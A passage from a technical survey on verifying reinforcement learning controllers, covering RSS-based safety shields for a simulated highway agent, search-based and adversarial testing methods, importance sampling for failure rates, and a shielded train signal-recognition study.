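For a rear car at 25 metres per second, the safe gap changes with the speed of the car in front:

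| Speed of the front car | Safe gap for accelerating | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s | 27.5 m | 40 m |
| 25 m/s | 55 m | 40 m |
| 20 m/s | 77.5 m | 40 m |
| 0 m/s | 117.5 m | 40 m |

The fixed rule is too strict behind a faster car and too lax in the other three cases.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the one in front. While the gap is safe, the driver may do anything. When it becomes unsafe, the driver must brake once the reaction time has passed, and keep braking until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped, and the formula guarantees enough room for this. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) contains formal safety theorems for RSS, with separate ones for cars driving in the same direction and for cars driving towards each other.

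The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than b_max. If it can brake at 8 metres per second squared instead of 5, the safe gap in the example grows from 77.5 to 92.5 metres. If its braking had no limit, every driver would have to treat the car ahead as stationary, and traffic could not flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set these values.

In Leuschel's B model, ProB disables FASTER if accelerating could violate the RSS distance, and IDLE if the distance is already too short at the current speed. It disables a lane change if the new position would be too close to another vehicle. SLOWER is the default when everything else is unsafe. The only exception is when the car in front is too close and getting closer while a car ahead in a neighbouring lane is pulling away, because changing lanes is then safer than braking.

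### The second highway study

In a second study, Vu compared this shield with the fixed distances. He first removed the minimum speed of 20 metres per second, which had caused most of the remaining crashes. The agents could now choose target speeds from 0 to 40 metres per second in steps of 5, and the speed reward rose linearly over the same range. At first, the agents drove more slowly than the other vehicles and ended up alone on the road. Vu then raised the reward for top speed from 0.4 to 1.

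He trained new versions of Base and Higher Penalty without a shield, because he wanted them to experience bad driving too. The network design, the training time and the penalties for crashing stayed the same. He also trained a third agent, Adversarial, to drive dangerously. Its reward was 2 for top speed, 0.5 for changing lanes and 1 for a collision. Each agent then drove 1,000 runs of up to 60 seconds in each setting. These are the shares of runs without a crash:

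| Agent | No shield | Fixed distances | RSS formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 93.0% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Higher Penalty | 98.0% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Adversarial | 0.5% | 23.9% | 98.7% |

Without a shield, the new Base did about as well as the old Base did with the fixed distances (91.8 per cent), so giving the car a working brake and a different reward helped about as much as the first shield.

Neither shield reduced performance much. With either one, Base's average speed fell from 21.0 to 20.8 metres per second, and its average distance rose from 1,219 to 1,246 metres because fewer runs ended early. Base spent 46 seconds per run in the right lane with the RSS shield, compared with 51 seconds without a shield. The reward totals match a calculation in which Vu scored each agent with its own reward function, so they are not comparable between Base and Higher Penalty.

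### Why only the reckless agent could separate the shields

For Base and Higher Penalty, the two shields differ by one crash in 1,000 runs, which is no evidence that either shield is better. Even if the true crash rate were 1 in 1,000 with both shields, a set of 1,000 runs would contain no crash 37 per cent of the time.

More runs would help only slowly, because a shield makes a difference only when the agent would otherwise take a dangerous action. The two shields differ most when the ego vehicle is approaching a much slower car, which these agents seldom did. They averaged 21 metres per second or slightly less, so some of their runs may again have ended on an empty road.

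The Adversarial agent constantly tried to do what the shields are there to prevent. It crashed in 761 of 1,000 runs with the fixed-distance shield and in 13 with the RSS shield, a difference too large for random variation to explain. A fixed gap of 40 metres is nearly useless when the agent drives at up to 40 metres per second, whereas the RSS distance grows with speed.

Most of the 13 crashes happened at top speed, and Vu relates them to the distance at which the ego vehicle perceives other cars. He writes that the braking distance was shorter than the perception distance, but only a longer braking distance would explain a crash. Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues, in *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, give the perception range in this simulator as 200 metres between the centres of the cars, which leaves a gap of 195 metres when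 a car first comes into view. At 40 metres per second, the ego vehicle travels 40 metres during its one-second reaction time and another 160 while braking at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 5 metres more than that gap to stop behind a stationary car.

A distance of 160 metres would be enough behind a car that is travelling at 20 metres per second and then brakes. But if the ego vehicle brakes at only 4 metres per second squared on average, it needs 200 metres there too. The agent also observes only the four nearest cars, so it does not see the car in front if four cars in other lanes are closer.

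The shield cannot keep a safe distance from a car that is missing from its state. A simple repair would be lowering the top speed to 35 metres per second, at which the car can stop in 157.5 metres, including reaction time. This would apply the fourth RSS rule, on limited visibility, which Leuschel's model leaves out.

The Adversarial agent is a demanding test but not the worst possible one. A collision earns it 1 point and ends the run, while each further second at top speed earns 2. Its reward therefore favours reckless driving over deliberate crashing, and an agent that looked for gaps in the rules might find more of them. The other drivers behaved as usual, so the test covers bad decisions by the ego vehicle but not unusually hard braking by others.

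### Solutions to the ABZ 2025 case study

Leuschel, Vu and Rutenkolk made the highway a case study for ABZ 2025, a conference on formal methods such as B. They supplied a written specification and agents trained for the simulator, and other groups applied their own methods to the case study.

Prebet and colleagues used the theorem prover KeYmaera X for their single-lane proof, which rules out collisions on trips of any length when reaction times vary up to a fixed maximum and braking strength varies between known limits. Their condition for accelerating is equivalent to the RSS formula, and they also derived a condition for keeping the same speed. In the example with cars at 25 and 20 metres per second, accelerating requires a gap of at least 77.5 metres, and keeping the same speed requires at least 47.5. Braking is always permitted, and in this example it avoids a crash if the gap is at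 least 22.5 metres when braking begins.

They used these conditions to build two shields for a neural network trained in the simulator. One brakes whenever the network chooses an unsafe action, and the other picks the safe action that the network ranks highest. In a test of 1,000 runs, the car in front made an emergency stop, and every run began in a situation where braking could still prevent a crash. Without a shield, the agent crashed in 99.6 per cent of the runs. With either shield, it never crashed, and its average reward rose from 5.4 to 16.5. With the second shield, the agent kept its speed in 6.3 per cent of the steps, which it never did with the first, but this made no difference to the reward.

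The agent had learned in traffic where cars in front hardly ever brake hard, so Prebet and colleagues trained a second network in traffic where other cars made emergency stops. Most training episodes began in situations where a crash was avoidable. This network had no crashes in 1,000 test runs without a shield. But a mathematical search for unsafe decisions returned 11,059 regions of states, and simulations started from these regions led to 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic. These starting points may be very rare on the road, so the figure is not a crash rate. It does show that the test runs had missed many faults and that the network still needed a shield.

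Bombarda and colleagues wrote their rules as an abstract state machine, a formal model made of conditional updates. They checked it with the Asmeta tools before running it alongside the supplied agents. The model serves as a post-shield that replaces the agent's action. It brakes if the gap is below the RSS distance, accelerates if the gap is much larger, and moves right if the right lane is free. They report that the shield was effective and fast enough to run with the simulator.

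Bombarda and colleagues also wrote a more cautious version, which always assumes that the ego vehicle is at top speed and the car in front is stationary. With a top speed of 40 metres per second and the other values used above, this requires a gap of 245 metres. Since the ego vehicle cannot see that far, it would brake behind every car it sees. Their rule for the right lane, however, is too permissive. It counts the lane as free if no car would be visible in front after the change, so a fast car approaching from behind does not prevent the change. They leave more complex situations with several lanes to future work.

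### When no action is safe

An ego vehicle with cars close on all sides may have no action that guarantees its safety. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this, since such situations arise on any highway with more than two lanes and a car could avoid them only by staying parked. They aim instead for a car that never causes an accident, and they argue that no accidents would happen if every driver followed the rules.

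This answer concerns responsibility, but Vu requires the agent to avoid collisions, whoever causes them. Any guarantee of that has to be conditional, because a crash is unavoidable from some starting positions. Prebet and colleagues exclude those positions from their proof and show that a car starting from any other position always has a safe action left. A shield computed with an opponent in place of probabilities gives the same guarantee. The fixed distances do not, because they can permit an action that leads to a state from which no action prevents a crash. Outside the safe states, a shield can still select the least dangerous action, but without any guarantee.

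### Good results from a bad driver

The Adversarial agent with the RSS shield crashed less often than the Higher Penalty agent without one (1.3 against 2.0 per cent). Anyone who saw only the shielded result would mistake an agent trained to drive recklessly for a careful driver. If the shield failed, or its rules did not cover a situation, almost every run would end in a crash.

Developers can detect this by testing the agent with and without the shield, as Vu did, and counting how often the shield overrules the agent's first choice. The counting is easy in Vu's setup because the network already calculates a value for each of the five actions. An agent that the shield overrules once an hour relies on it far less than one that it overrules every few seconds, even if neither has crashed.

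Whether to use the shield during training is less clear. The shield prevents damage, and the review reports that it often speeds up learning because the agent spends more time in safe situations. But an agent that never meets danger may not learn to avoid it. Training without a shield, as Vu did, causes no real damage in a simulator, but the damage may matter more for a robot that learns in the real world.

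### Errors in the model behind the shield

Prebet and colleagues found that their proof did not apply to the agents supplied with the case study. In the specification, braking always slows a moving car. In the simulator, the agents' brake action only lowers the target speed by 5 metres per second. A car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 therefore speeds up to 15 when the agent brakes. The researchers had to train new agents whose actions set the acceleration directly.

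Even then, the simulator produced crashes that the proof rules out. In 181 of the situations that led to crashes in ordinary traffic, the second agent's car crashed even if it made an emergency stop. The simulator moves the cars in short steps, while the proof treats motion as continuous. With 100 steps per second instead of 10, these crashes disappeared, but almost all the crashes caused by the network's decisions remained.

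One reply to this objection is that a shield makes its assumptions explicit, so a program can check them while the car is driving. One of the shields Prebet and colleagues used normally checks whether the traffic is behaving as the model predicts, and relies on its proof only while it is. The simulated highway traffic differed from the model so often that this check would have switched the shield off most of the time. The researchers relaxed the check to test only whether braking could still avoid a crash from the current state. They also had to widen the range of permitted speeds, because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside its own limits.

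## Steering the simulation towards rare failures

Prebet and colleagues used a mathematical search to find crashes that 1,000 test runs had missed, but the search required the network's weights and a proof about the traffic. A developer who has only a simulator and a stated requirement can still search for failures by using the results of earlier runs to choose the next ones. This matters most when failures are rare. For the simulated humanoid that fell once in about 110,000 episodes, most test budgets would run out before the first fall.

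### Measuring how close a run came to failing

Checking only whether each run satisfies a property can't guide a search towards the first failure, because every run before it gives the same result. Falsification instead gives each run a number called the robustness value, which is positive if the run satisfies the property and negative if it violates it. The further the value is from zero, the larger the margin. The developer writes the property in a temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually", and each operator has a rule for calculating the value. An optimiser then varies the simulation's conditions to make the value as low as possible.

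For the property "always keep at least 10 metres from the car in front", let g(t) be the gap at step t. The robustness value is

ρ = min (g(t) − 10)

where the minimum runs over all steps. Here is a trace with five steps:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (m) | 31 | 22 | 14 | 11 | 13 |
| Gap − 10 | 21 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The lowest entry is 1, so ρ = 1, and the car kept its distance with one metre to spare. If the gap in step 4 were 9 metres, ρ would be −1. For "eventually", ρ is the maximum over the steps instead of the minimum. "And" takes the lower of two values, "or" takes the higher, and "not" reverses the sign.

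Suppose two cars are driving at 20 metres per second with a gap of 30 metres. The car in front brakes to a standstill, and the agent responds one second later by braking at 5 metres per second squared. The optimiser controls how hard the front car brakes:

| Braking of the front car (m/s²) | Smallest gap (m) | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 10 |
| 4.5 | 14.4 | 4.4 |
| 5.5 | 6.4 | −3.6 |

The first two runs satisfy the property, but they show that harder braking lowers the value. The optimiser therefore increases the braking and finds a violation.

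The value can also misdirect the optimiser. Vu's distance rule requires 10 metres lengthways or 2 metres sideways, so the value for another car is the higher of |x| − 10 and |y| − 2. A car 13 metres ahead in the same lane scores 3. A car directly alongside in the next lane, 4 metres away, scores 2, so the optimiser would rank this harmless car as the greater danger. Dividing each difference by its limit gives 0.3 and 1, which ranks the two cars correctly, but the developer must choose such scales.

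The search is also harder when an agent chooses among a few actions, because a small change in conditions can switch its action and abruptly change the result. If the vehicle ahead brakes slightly harder, for example, the agent may change lanes, and the smallest gap may jump from 14 metres to 50. An optimiser that only moves towards smaller gaps would not try braking harder than that, even if doing so led to a crash. Restarting the search from different conditions reduces the risk of missing such a failure.

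### Starting the agent close to danger

*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler, Cano and colleagues, 2022) introduced one of the first testing frameworks for reinforcement learning agents. The framework looks for dangerous situations without using the agent. The researchers used it to test agents that play the video game Super Mario Bros., where a safety violation means losing a life.

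Their framework first uses depth-first search to find a way through the level. The search follows one sequence of actions until Mario dies, then returns to the most recent state with an untried action and continues from there. Once Mario reaches the goal, the successful sequence becomes the reference trace. The boundary states are the states on this trace to which the search had to return. From these states, Mario can still survive, but at least one action may make his death unavoidable. On the slippery road to the wall, (2, 2) is a boundary state because braking may still save the car, while the other two actions cannot.

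Since an action can have several results, the search tries each action many times. If the least likely result has probability p, seeing it at least once with confidence c takes

log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

repetitions. For p = 0.1 and 90 per cent confidence, this is 22. For p = 0.01, it is 230. The confidence applies to one result of one action, however. With ten independent results of probability 0.1, a search with 22 repetitions would miss at least one of them almost two thirds of the time.

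To test an agent, the framework replays the reference trace up to a boundary state and lets the agent play the next 40 steps. The test fails if Mario dies in that time. Tappler and colleagues ran each test ten times. They also started the agent slightly before or after each boundary state, and tried every combination of actions in the last k steps before it. With five actions and k = 2, that makes 25 tests per boundary state.

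The three agents tested had different sets of actions. The agent that could only run and jump to the right failed 10 per cent of the tests at the boundary states, and the agent with the most actions failed 38 per cent. Every type of test found violations by every agent. For the agent with the most actions, starting slightly before or after a boundary state also exposed failures that starting exactly there had missed. The comparison may favour the two-action agent, because the search used only those two actions and so probably led to situations this agent had seen in training.

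The reference trace follows only one route through the level. To reach other places, the framework inserts, removes, changes and appends actions, and sometimes joins parts of two sequences. It favours sequences that visit new states and earn a high reward. The researchers used these mutated sequences to test performance, not safety. They let an agent take over partway through a sequence and compared its reward with what the rest of the sequence would have earned. Although a fixed sequence cannot react to anything, only the well-trained two-action agent did better than the sequences when the agents took over early.

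The search took a few minutes on a laptop and the mutation took a few hours, whereas training had taken several days on a computing cluster.

### Evolving episodes with a fault predictor

Also in 2022, *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, presented STARLA, which combines and mutates whole episodes. It starts with 1,500 ordinary runs of the agent and favours episodes where the reward was low, the agent's choice of action was uncertain, or a learned model predicts a fault.

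The predictor is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote. It needs states that recur, but the data for Cart-Pole contained about 250,000 different ones. STARLA therefore groups states by the agent's Q values. It divides each value by a number d, rounds up, and puts states with the same results in one group. With d = 1, a state with the values 6.2 and 5.1 and a state with 6.7 and 5.9 are in the same group, since both give 7 and 6. A state with 6.2 and 4.9 gives 7 and 5, so it is in a different group. The predictor learns only from the set of groups an episode visited, not their order.

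The choice of d matters a great deal, as these results for Cart-Pole show:

| d | Groups | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 195,073 | 63% |
| 1 | 1,035 | 97% |
| 100 | 4 | 77% |

About 65 per cent of the episodes had no fault, so always predicting "no fault" would have done slightly better than the predictor with the finest grouping.

STARLA creates new episodes by taking two that pass through the same group and swapping everything after that point. It does not simulate the results, which saves time but can produce episodes that would not occur in a real run. Less often, it changes one state slightly, for example by tilting the pole, and simulates the agent from there. After at most ten generations, it runs the most promising episodes in the simulator and keeps those that fail.

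Zolfagharian and colleagues compared STARLA with random testing for the same number of episodes. A fault meant that the cart left its track in Cart-Pole, or that the car crossed the left edge in Mountain Car:

| Task | Episodes | Faulty episodes, STARLA | Faulty episodes, random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 5,441 | 2,367 | 1,789 |
| Mountain Car | 2,948 | 466 | 390 |

STARLA found 32 per cent more faulty episodes in Cart-Pole and 19 per cent more in Mountain Car. These figures leave out the 1,500 initial runs, which a developer may already have. Including them reduces the advantage to 25 and 11 per cent.

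None of these failures was rare, since random runs failed 33 per cent of the time in Cart-Pole and 13 per cent in Mountain Car. If an agent failed once in 10,000 episodes, 1,500 random runs would probably contain no failures for the predictor to learn from. STARLA can add episodes from training, when the agent still failed often, but the finished agent may no longer make those mistakes. The study therefore shows that the method finds more failures than random testing when failures are common, but not how well it finds rare ones.

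Zolfagharian and colleagues also trained decision trees on the failures, which gave short rules for when the agent fails that are useful for repairs. One rule for Cart-Pole describes a cart close to the right end of the track with the pole leaning far to the right. The agent then has to push right to catch the pole, and the cart leaves the track. Because no testing method can guarantee finding every violation in advance, *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring* (Zolfagharian, 2024) adds a monitor that uses the same grouping of Q values to predict failures while the agent is running.

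### Training an opponent

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to search for failures. They train an adversary that controls part of the environment, such as another car, and reward it when the tested agent fails. The surroundings cause the failures here, whereas Vu's test put a reckless ego vehicle in normal traffic. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes a deep Q-learning agent that searches for driving scenarios with as many collisions as possible.

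Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021), in *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods*, trained an agent to cross a grid of 6 × 6 cells without meeting an opponent. These are the collision rates after 2,000 training episodes:

| Opponent | Agent sees only its own cell | Agent also sees neighbouring cells |
|---|---|---|
| patrols five cells | 20% | 0% |
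| patrols three cells | 40% | 7% |
| learns alongside the agent | 86% | about 40% |

When the agent could see the neighbouring cells, the two patrolling opponents rarely caught it, but the learning opponent still did about 40 per cent of the time. An assessment with only the patrolling opponents would therefore have made the agent look safe.

The researchers then changed the agent's algorithm so that it dropped its preferred action whenever that action led to the opponent. Collisions fell to almost zero, but the model checker PRISM calculated a probability of 0 that the agent would ever reach its goal, because it spent its time avoiding the opponent. Tests against an adversary should therefore check progress towards the goal as well as safety.

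Training an adversary takes many simulated steps, which require a lot of computation in a detailed simulator. In *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, Beard and Baheri (2022) reduced the computation by combining a detailed simulator with a simpler one. On a 4 × 4 grid, an adversary tried to intercept a system that always took the closest free step towards its goal. In the detailed simulator, a move out of a puddle succeeded only 20 per cent of the time, an effect the simpler simulator left out.

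The program counts how often the adversary has tried each action in each state. It switches to the detailed simulator after enough familiar situations, and can switch back to the less detailed one when the adversary reaches unfamiliar ones. Early in the search, this method found up to six times as many failures per sample as training in the detailed simulator alone. The advantage disappeared once the adversary had learned the task. The tested system followed a fixed rule and the grid was tiny, so the factor of six may not hold for a neural network in traffic.

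Adversaries also tend to repeat the first failure they find. To prevent this, Beard and Baheri take a sequence that the adversary has already learned well and lower the reward for the one decision where the best action is furthest ahead of the second best. With the largest reduction they tried, the adversary found up to 15 per cent more failures.

### A common tool for different searches

Researchers usually wrote such methods for a few environments, which made them hard to compare or reuse. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that works with any environment that has the standard functions reset, which starts an episode, and step, which carries out an action. The developer writes code that runs before or after these functions. On the highway, this code might place a slow car ahead of the ego vehicle after every reset. The search method is separate from the simulator,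 so a developer can replace either one without rewriting the other.

Gross and colleagues used Gimitest to compare three searches on a well-trained agent for Lunar Lander. Each search varied the sideways and vertical force on the spacecraft at the start. Random testing chose the forces by chance, while an evolutionary search kept those that led to the lowest rewards. Fuzzing kept a pool of inputs that revealed weaknesses and prioritized those where the agent was most sensitive.

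The agent landed safely after most of the initial forces tested. The evolutionary search and fuzzing found separate clusters of failures, while random testing showed that the agent was especially unsafe when pushed downwards and to the right. These results are a good reason to keep some random runs in any search, because a method that concentrates on the first failures it finds can examine one cluster closely and reveal little about the rest.

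Another experiment examined whether the agent could have avoided a failure. Gross and colleagues looked for cases in which a Cart-Pole agent succeeded from one starting state but failed from an easier one, with the pole closer to vertical. They found more than 100. An agent that manages the harder task should normally manage the easier one, so these failures suggest faults in the policy rather than impossible situations. Muškardin's comparison of two agents has a similar purpose, but Gross and colleagues' test needs only one agent.

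Gimitest cannot yet run tests in parallel, which seriously limits searches with tens of thousands of episodes. Gross and colleagues have also not yet studied environments that depend on an external simulator such as CARLA.

### From found failures to a failure rate

About 44 per cent of the episodes that STARLA ran in Cart-Pole failed, as did 38 per cent in Super Mario Bros. These figures are not the agents' failure rates, because STARLA selected episodes that looked likely to fail. Importance sampling can correct for this selection if the developer knows each run's probability both in ordinary traffic and in the altered simulation.

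Suppose the car in front brakes hard in 1 per cent of ordinary runs, and the agent crashes in 40 per cent of those runs and in no others. The true crash rate is 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004. To see more crashes, the developer makes the car brake hard in half of all simulated runs. Each run then receives a weight w = p/q, its ordinary probability divided by its simulated probability:

| | p | q | Weight | Runs | Crashes |
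|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 500 | 200 |
| No hard braking | 0.99 | 0.5 | 1.98 | 500 | 0 |

Each crash has a weight of 0.02, so the estimated crash rate is 200 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.004, which is the true rate. Without the weights, the estimate would be 200 / 1,000 = 0.2. The method is unbiased because a run with true probability p that is sampled with probability q and weighted by p/q contributes q · p/q = p on average.

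The estimate is also much more precise. In 1,000 ordinary runs, the developer would expect only four crashes, and the typical error (one standard deviation) would be 0.2 percentage points, half the crash rate itself. With importance sampling, the typical error is 0.025 points. The developer would need about 62,000 ordinary runs to match that precision.

Making hard braking too frequent can make the estimate unreliable. Suppose the agent also crashes once in 1,000 runs without hard braking, which raises the true rate to about 0.5 per cent, and the developer now makes the car brake hard in 99.9 per cent of runs. Each remaining run has a weight of 0.99/0.001 = 990. A sample of 1,000 contains about one such run, and it almost never ends in a crash, so the estimate is nearly always close to 0.4 per cent. In about one in 1,000 samples, such a run ends in a crash and the estimate jumps above 99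 per cent. The average over all possible samples is still correct, but hardly any single sample gives an estimate close to the true rate.

Long runs cause the same problem because a run's weight is the product of the weights at each step. If the car in front brakes hard with probability 0.01 in each of 60 seconds, and the simulation raises this to 0.1, a run without hard braking has a weight of (0.99/0.9)⁶⁰, or about 304, while a run with six such events has a weight of 0.00017. Runs without hard braking make up more than half of ordinary runs but only about 2 in 1,000 simulated ones. For a measure such as average speed, 1,000 simulated runs provide about as much information as six ordinary ones.

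One safeguard is to draw a tenth of the runs from ordinary traffic and calculate each weight from the mixture of both sources, so that no weight can exceed 10. The developer should also check whether a few crashes account for most of the estimate, which is a sign that it is unreliable. An estimate can still be wrong without this sign, as the sample that settles near 0.4 per cent shows.

Falsification, STARLA and the search in Super Mario Bros. do not provide q, because each new run depends on the results of earlier ones in a complicated way. The failures they find can still show which events to make more frequent. The developer then chooses fixed probabilities for those events and estimates the failure rate from fresh runs. An ordinary SimB file makes this easy, because it lists the probabilities. In the highway simulator, the developer would have to find every random choice in the code and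 record its probability.

### Deciding whether a failure matters

A search may find crashes that happen only if other road users behave implausibly. Adaptive stress testing therefore looks for the most probable failures. Beard and Baheri describe it as having been applied to aircraft collision avoidance and self-driving cars. A common method is to reward the adversary for a failure and add the logarithm of the probability of each of its actions. Logarithms turn a product of probabilities into a sum, so the adversary can receive part of its score at each step.

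For example, a crash caused by one driver braking hard, an event with probability 0.001, scores ln 0.001 = −6.9. A crash that requires two such independent events scores −13.8. If both crashes earn the same bonus, the adversary learns to prefer the more likely one. This ranking is accurate only if the probabilities are. When two drivers brake for the same obstacle, the events are not independent, and multiplying their probabilities greatly underestimates the chance that both happen.

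Other checks test whether a failure is possible. Beard and Baheri discard any failure that contains a step the detailed simulator does not allow. ProB could do the same for the highway with a B model that restricted the other cars' movements. It could then reject a trace in which a car jumps ten metres to the side, whichever search had produced it.

STARLA's check is weaker. When the agent departs from a stored episode during the final run, the program gives the agent the stored state in place of the current one, and discards the episode only if the agent still chooses a different action. Zolfagharian and colleagues justify this by arguing that real sensors are imprecise. They also report that in 94 per cent of such cases in Cart-Pole, the two states had a cosine distance below 0.25. But cosine distance compares only the proportions between the numbers in a state. If the cart's position and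 velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity all double, the distance between the original state and the new one is zero. Some of the failures STARLA finds may therefore require a larger observation error than any real sensor would make.

When a failure starts from a chosen state, the developer also has to ask whether the agent would ever reach that state itself. The search in Super Mario Bros. uses only states that some sequence of actions can reach, but a cautious agent might never choose those actions. To help find out, the developer could run the agent from ordinary starting states and record how close it comes to each boundary state.

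An improbable crash can still reveal a common fault. Suppose an adversary boxes in the ego vehicle with four cars, and the trace shows that the agent accelerates whenever both neighbouring lanes are occupied. Four drivers will hardly ever cooperate like this, but dense traffic often fills both neighbouring lanes. The developer can test the suspected cause by placing one car on each side and a slower one ahead, and counting how often the agent accelerates.

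## What a simulated result says about the real system

Vu's highway agents exist only in a simulator. Anyone who wants to apply results about them to a real car faces three gaps, which undermine different claims:

| Gap between | Example | What would reveal it | Claims it undermines |
|---|---|---|---|
| the formal model and the simulator | in the model braking always slows the car, while in the simulator the car may speed up | comparing every simulated step with the steps the model permits | proofs and calculations about the model, and shields based on them |
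| the simulator and the world | real tyres lose grip in the rain | matched runs, with the same agent and the same starting situation in both | simulated failure rates and the bounds on them |
| the tested situations and those met in use | the tests contain no roadworks | records from use, which show how often each situation occurs | overall failure rates, even if the tests took place on a real road |

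Prebet and colleagues found the braking example when they tried to apply their proof to the case study's agents. Closing the other two gaps requires evidence from outside the simulator, which nobody has for the highway. The Düsseldorf group came closer to the real world in a study of trains.

### A train that recognises signals

In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024), Gruteser, Roßbach, Vu, Leuschel and colleagues studied an autonomous train in a shunting yard, where locomotives move wagons between tracks. The learned part of the train recognises signals in camera images and is not a reinforcement learning agent. Ordinary software decides how far the train may move. The group had already verified this software in a B model, assuming that the train recognises every signal correctly.

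To test that assumption, they connected the real image recogniser to the B model through SimB's link to outside programs. The recogniser is a version of YOLOv8, a widely used neural network that draws boxes around objects in an image and names them. Each step of the simulation works as follows:

1. A program reads the train's position and the state of the signals from the B model, and picks a random video image that matches them.
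2. YOLOv8 looks for signals in the image.
3. If the certificate checker is on, it accepts or rejects what YOLOv8 found.
4. ProB executes one of three operations, for a correct signal, a wrong stop signal or a wrong permission signal. If there is no detection, it executes none of them.
5. With probability 0.25 the surroundings change, for example because a signal switches. Otherwise the train moves forward.

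A signal comes into view when the train is less than 10 distance units away. A run ends when a dangerous situation occurs or when the train cannot go any further. The researchers simulated 500 runs in each of six settings, with and without a shield and with different uses of the checker.

The shield relies on a map of the signals. It ignores detections where the map shows no signal, and it stops the train if YOLOv8 detects no signal where the map shows one.

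### The certificate checker

YOLOv8 searches the image and passes the checker a "certificate" containing the image, the box and the name of the signal. The checker only has to test whether the contents of the box fit that name. It is a short program with no learned parts, so developers could verify it by ordinary methods, although nobody had done so yet.

Roßbach and Leuschel (2023), in *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification*, wrote the rules for three German signals. Each signal shows two semicircles, angled at 0 degrees for Sh0, which means stop, and at 45 and 90 degrees for Sh1 and Wn7, which permit the train to pass. The checker looks for two separate shapes whose areas differ by at most 20 per cent and whose angles are within 18 degrees of the expected one.

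In a first test, Roßbach and Leuschel pasted signals into 28,283 pictures taken from trains, and varied the blur, noise and brightness. They tried three sizes of YOLOv8, which made between 3,545 and 5,944 false detections. The checker removed all but three or fewer of these. It also removed 10 to 15 per cent of the correct detections, which seemed an acceptable loss.

### Perfectly safe and useless

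These are the results of the train simulation:

| Shield | Checker applied to | Safe runs | Distance travelled | False detections | Correct detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | nothing | 100% | 6.4 | 500 | none |
| off | all but stop signals | 100% | 6.1 | 500 | none |
| off | all signals | 63.2% | 221.2 | 0 | 2,335 |
| on | nothing | 82.8% | 247.8 | 20,611 | 9,155 |
| on | all but stop signals | 80.4% | 247.0 | 20,993 | 8,929 |
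| on | all signals | 63.0% | 216.8 | 0 | 2,094 |

The train with neither shield nor checker has a perfect safety record because it hardly moved. YOLOv8 often detects stop signals that do not exist, and in each of the 500 runs the train stopped at the first of these, before it could see a real signal. It would be correct to conclude from 500 clean runs that the risk per run is below about 0.6 per cent, but that figure would be worthless to a railway. Gruteser and colleagues expected that a stationary train might look safe, so they also measured the distance travelled.

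With the shield alone, the train ignored the false stop signals and 82.8 per cent of its runs were safe. Adding the checker lowered this to 63.0 per cent, although the researchers had expected an improvement. The number of dangerous runs rose from 86 to 185, a difference too large to be explained by chance. With the checker on, the shield made almost no difference (63.0 per cent of runs were safe with it and 63.2 per cent without).

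Gruteser and colleagues found the cause by stepping through the recorded runs in ProB. The dangerous sequence begins with a signal that permits the train to pass. YOLOv8 recognises it and the checker confirms the detection, so the shield registers the expected signal and lets the train continue. Then the signal switches back to stop. YOLOv8 recognises this too, but the checker rejects the detection, so the software keeps the old permission and the train passes the stop signal.

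The fifth row of the table supports this explanation. When the checker left stop signals alone, 80.4 per cent of runs were safe, compared with 82.8 per cent without a checker, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with 500 runs per setting. A checker that treats permissions and stop signals in the same way is dangerous because, although rejecting a false permission stops the train, rejecting a true stop signal lets it go on.

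The traces also showed that the checker rejected stop signals unusually often in some scenes. One possible reason is that the published rules require the second shape's angle to be within 20 per cent of the first's. At 45 degrees this allows a difference of 9 degrees, but at 1 degree it allows only 0.2. The shapes in a stop signal are horizontal, and if the program follows this formula, two almost horizontal shapes at 1 and 2 degrees would fail the test.

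In the first test, the checker reduced the number of correct detections by at most 15 per cent, but in the simulation with the shield the number fell by 77 per cent. Shorter runs may explain some of this drop, but the distance travelled fell by only an eighth. The generated pictures were apparently a poor sample of what the train would encounter.

### Why matching the images was the hardest part

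The simulation makes sense only if the images match the state of the B model. When ProB switches a signal, the picture has to change, and when the software stops the train, the view has to stop moving. A video can't respond to these changes. The group had some success with a commercial train simulator, but it was not built for a model that moves in separate steps, and every run would have needed a new copy of the program. They therefore sorted images from several videos by position and signal, and picked a matching one at random in each step.

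This keeps the image consistent with the model, as long as somebody put it in the right collection. If an image of a stop signal were in the wrong collection, ProB would count a correct detection as a false one.

Drawing images at random also breaks up the sequence that a real train ride would produce. Fog or low sun could spoil every image of a real approach, and random drawing does not capture this. The error rates that modellers had earlier written into the SimB file by hand had the same weakness. Gruteser and colleagues state that they have not yet simulated real train rides, so the percentages in the table are useful for comparing the settings and finding faults, but not as estimates for a railway.

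### When simulated and real runs disagree

A simulator can hide failures that happen in reality or produce failures that do not. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls the first error false confidence and the second a false alarm. It reviews 235 studies of this problem in automated driving. Only 61 of them measured more than one kind of difference between simulation and reality, such as differences in the sensor images as well as in the car's behaviour.

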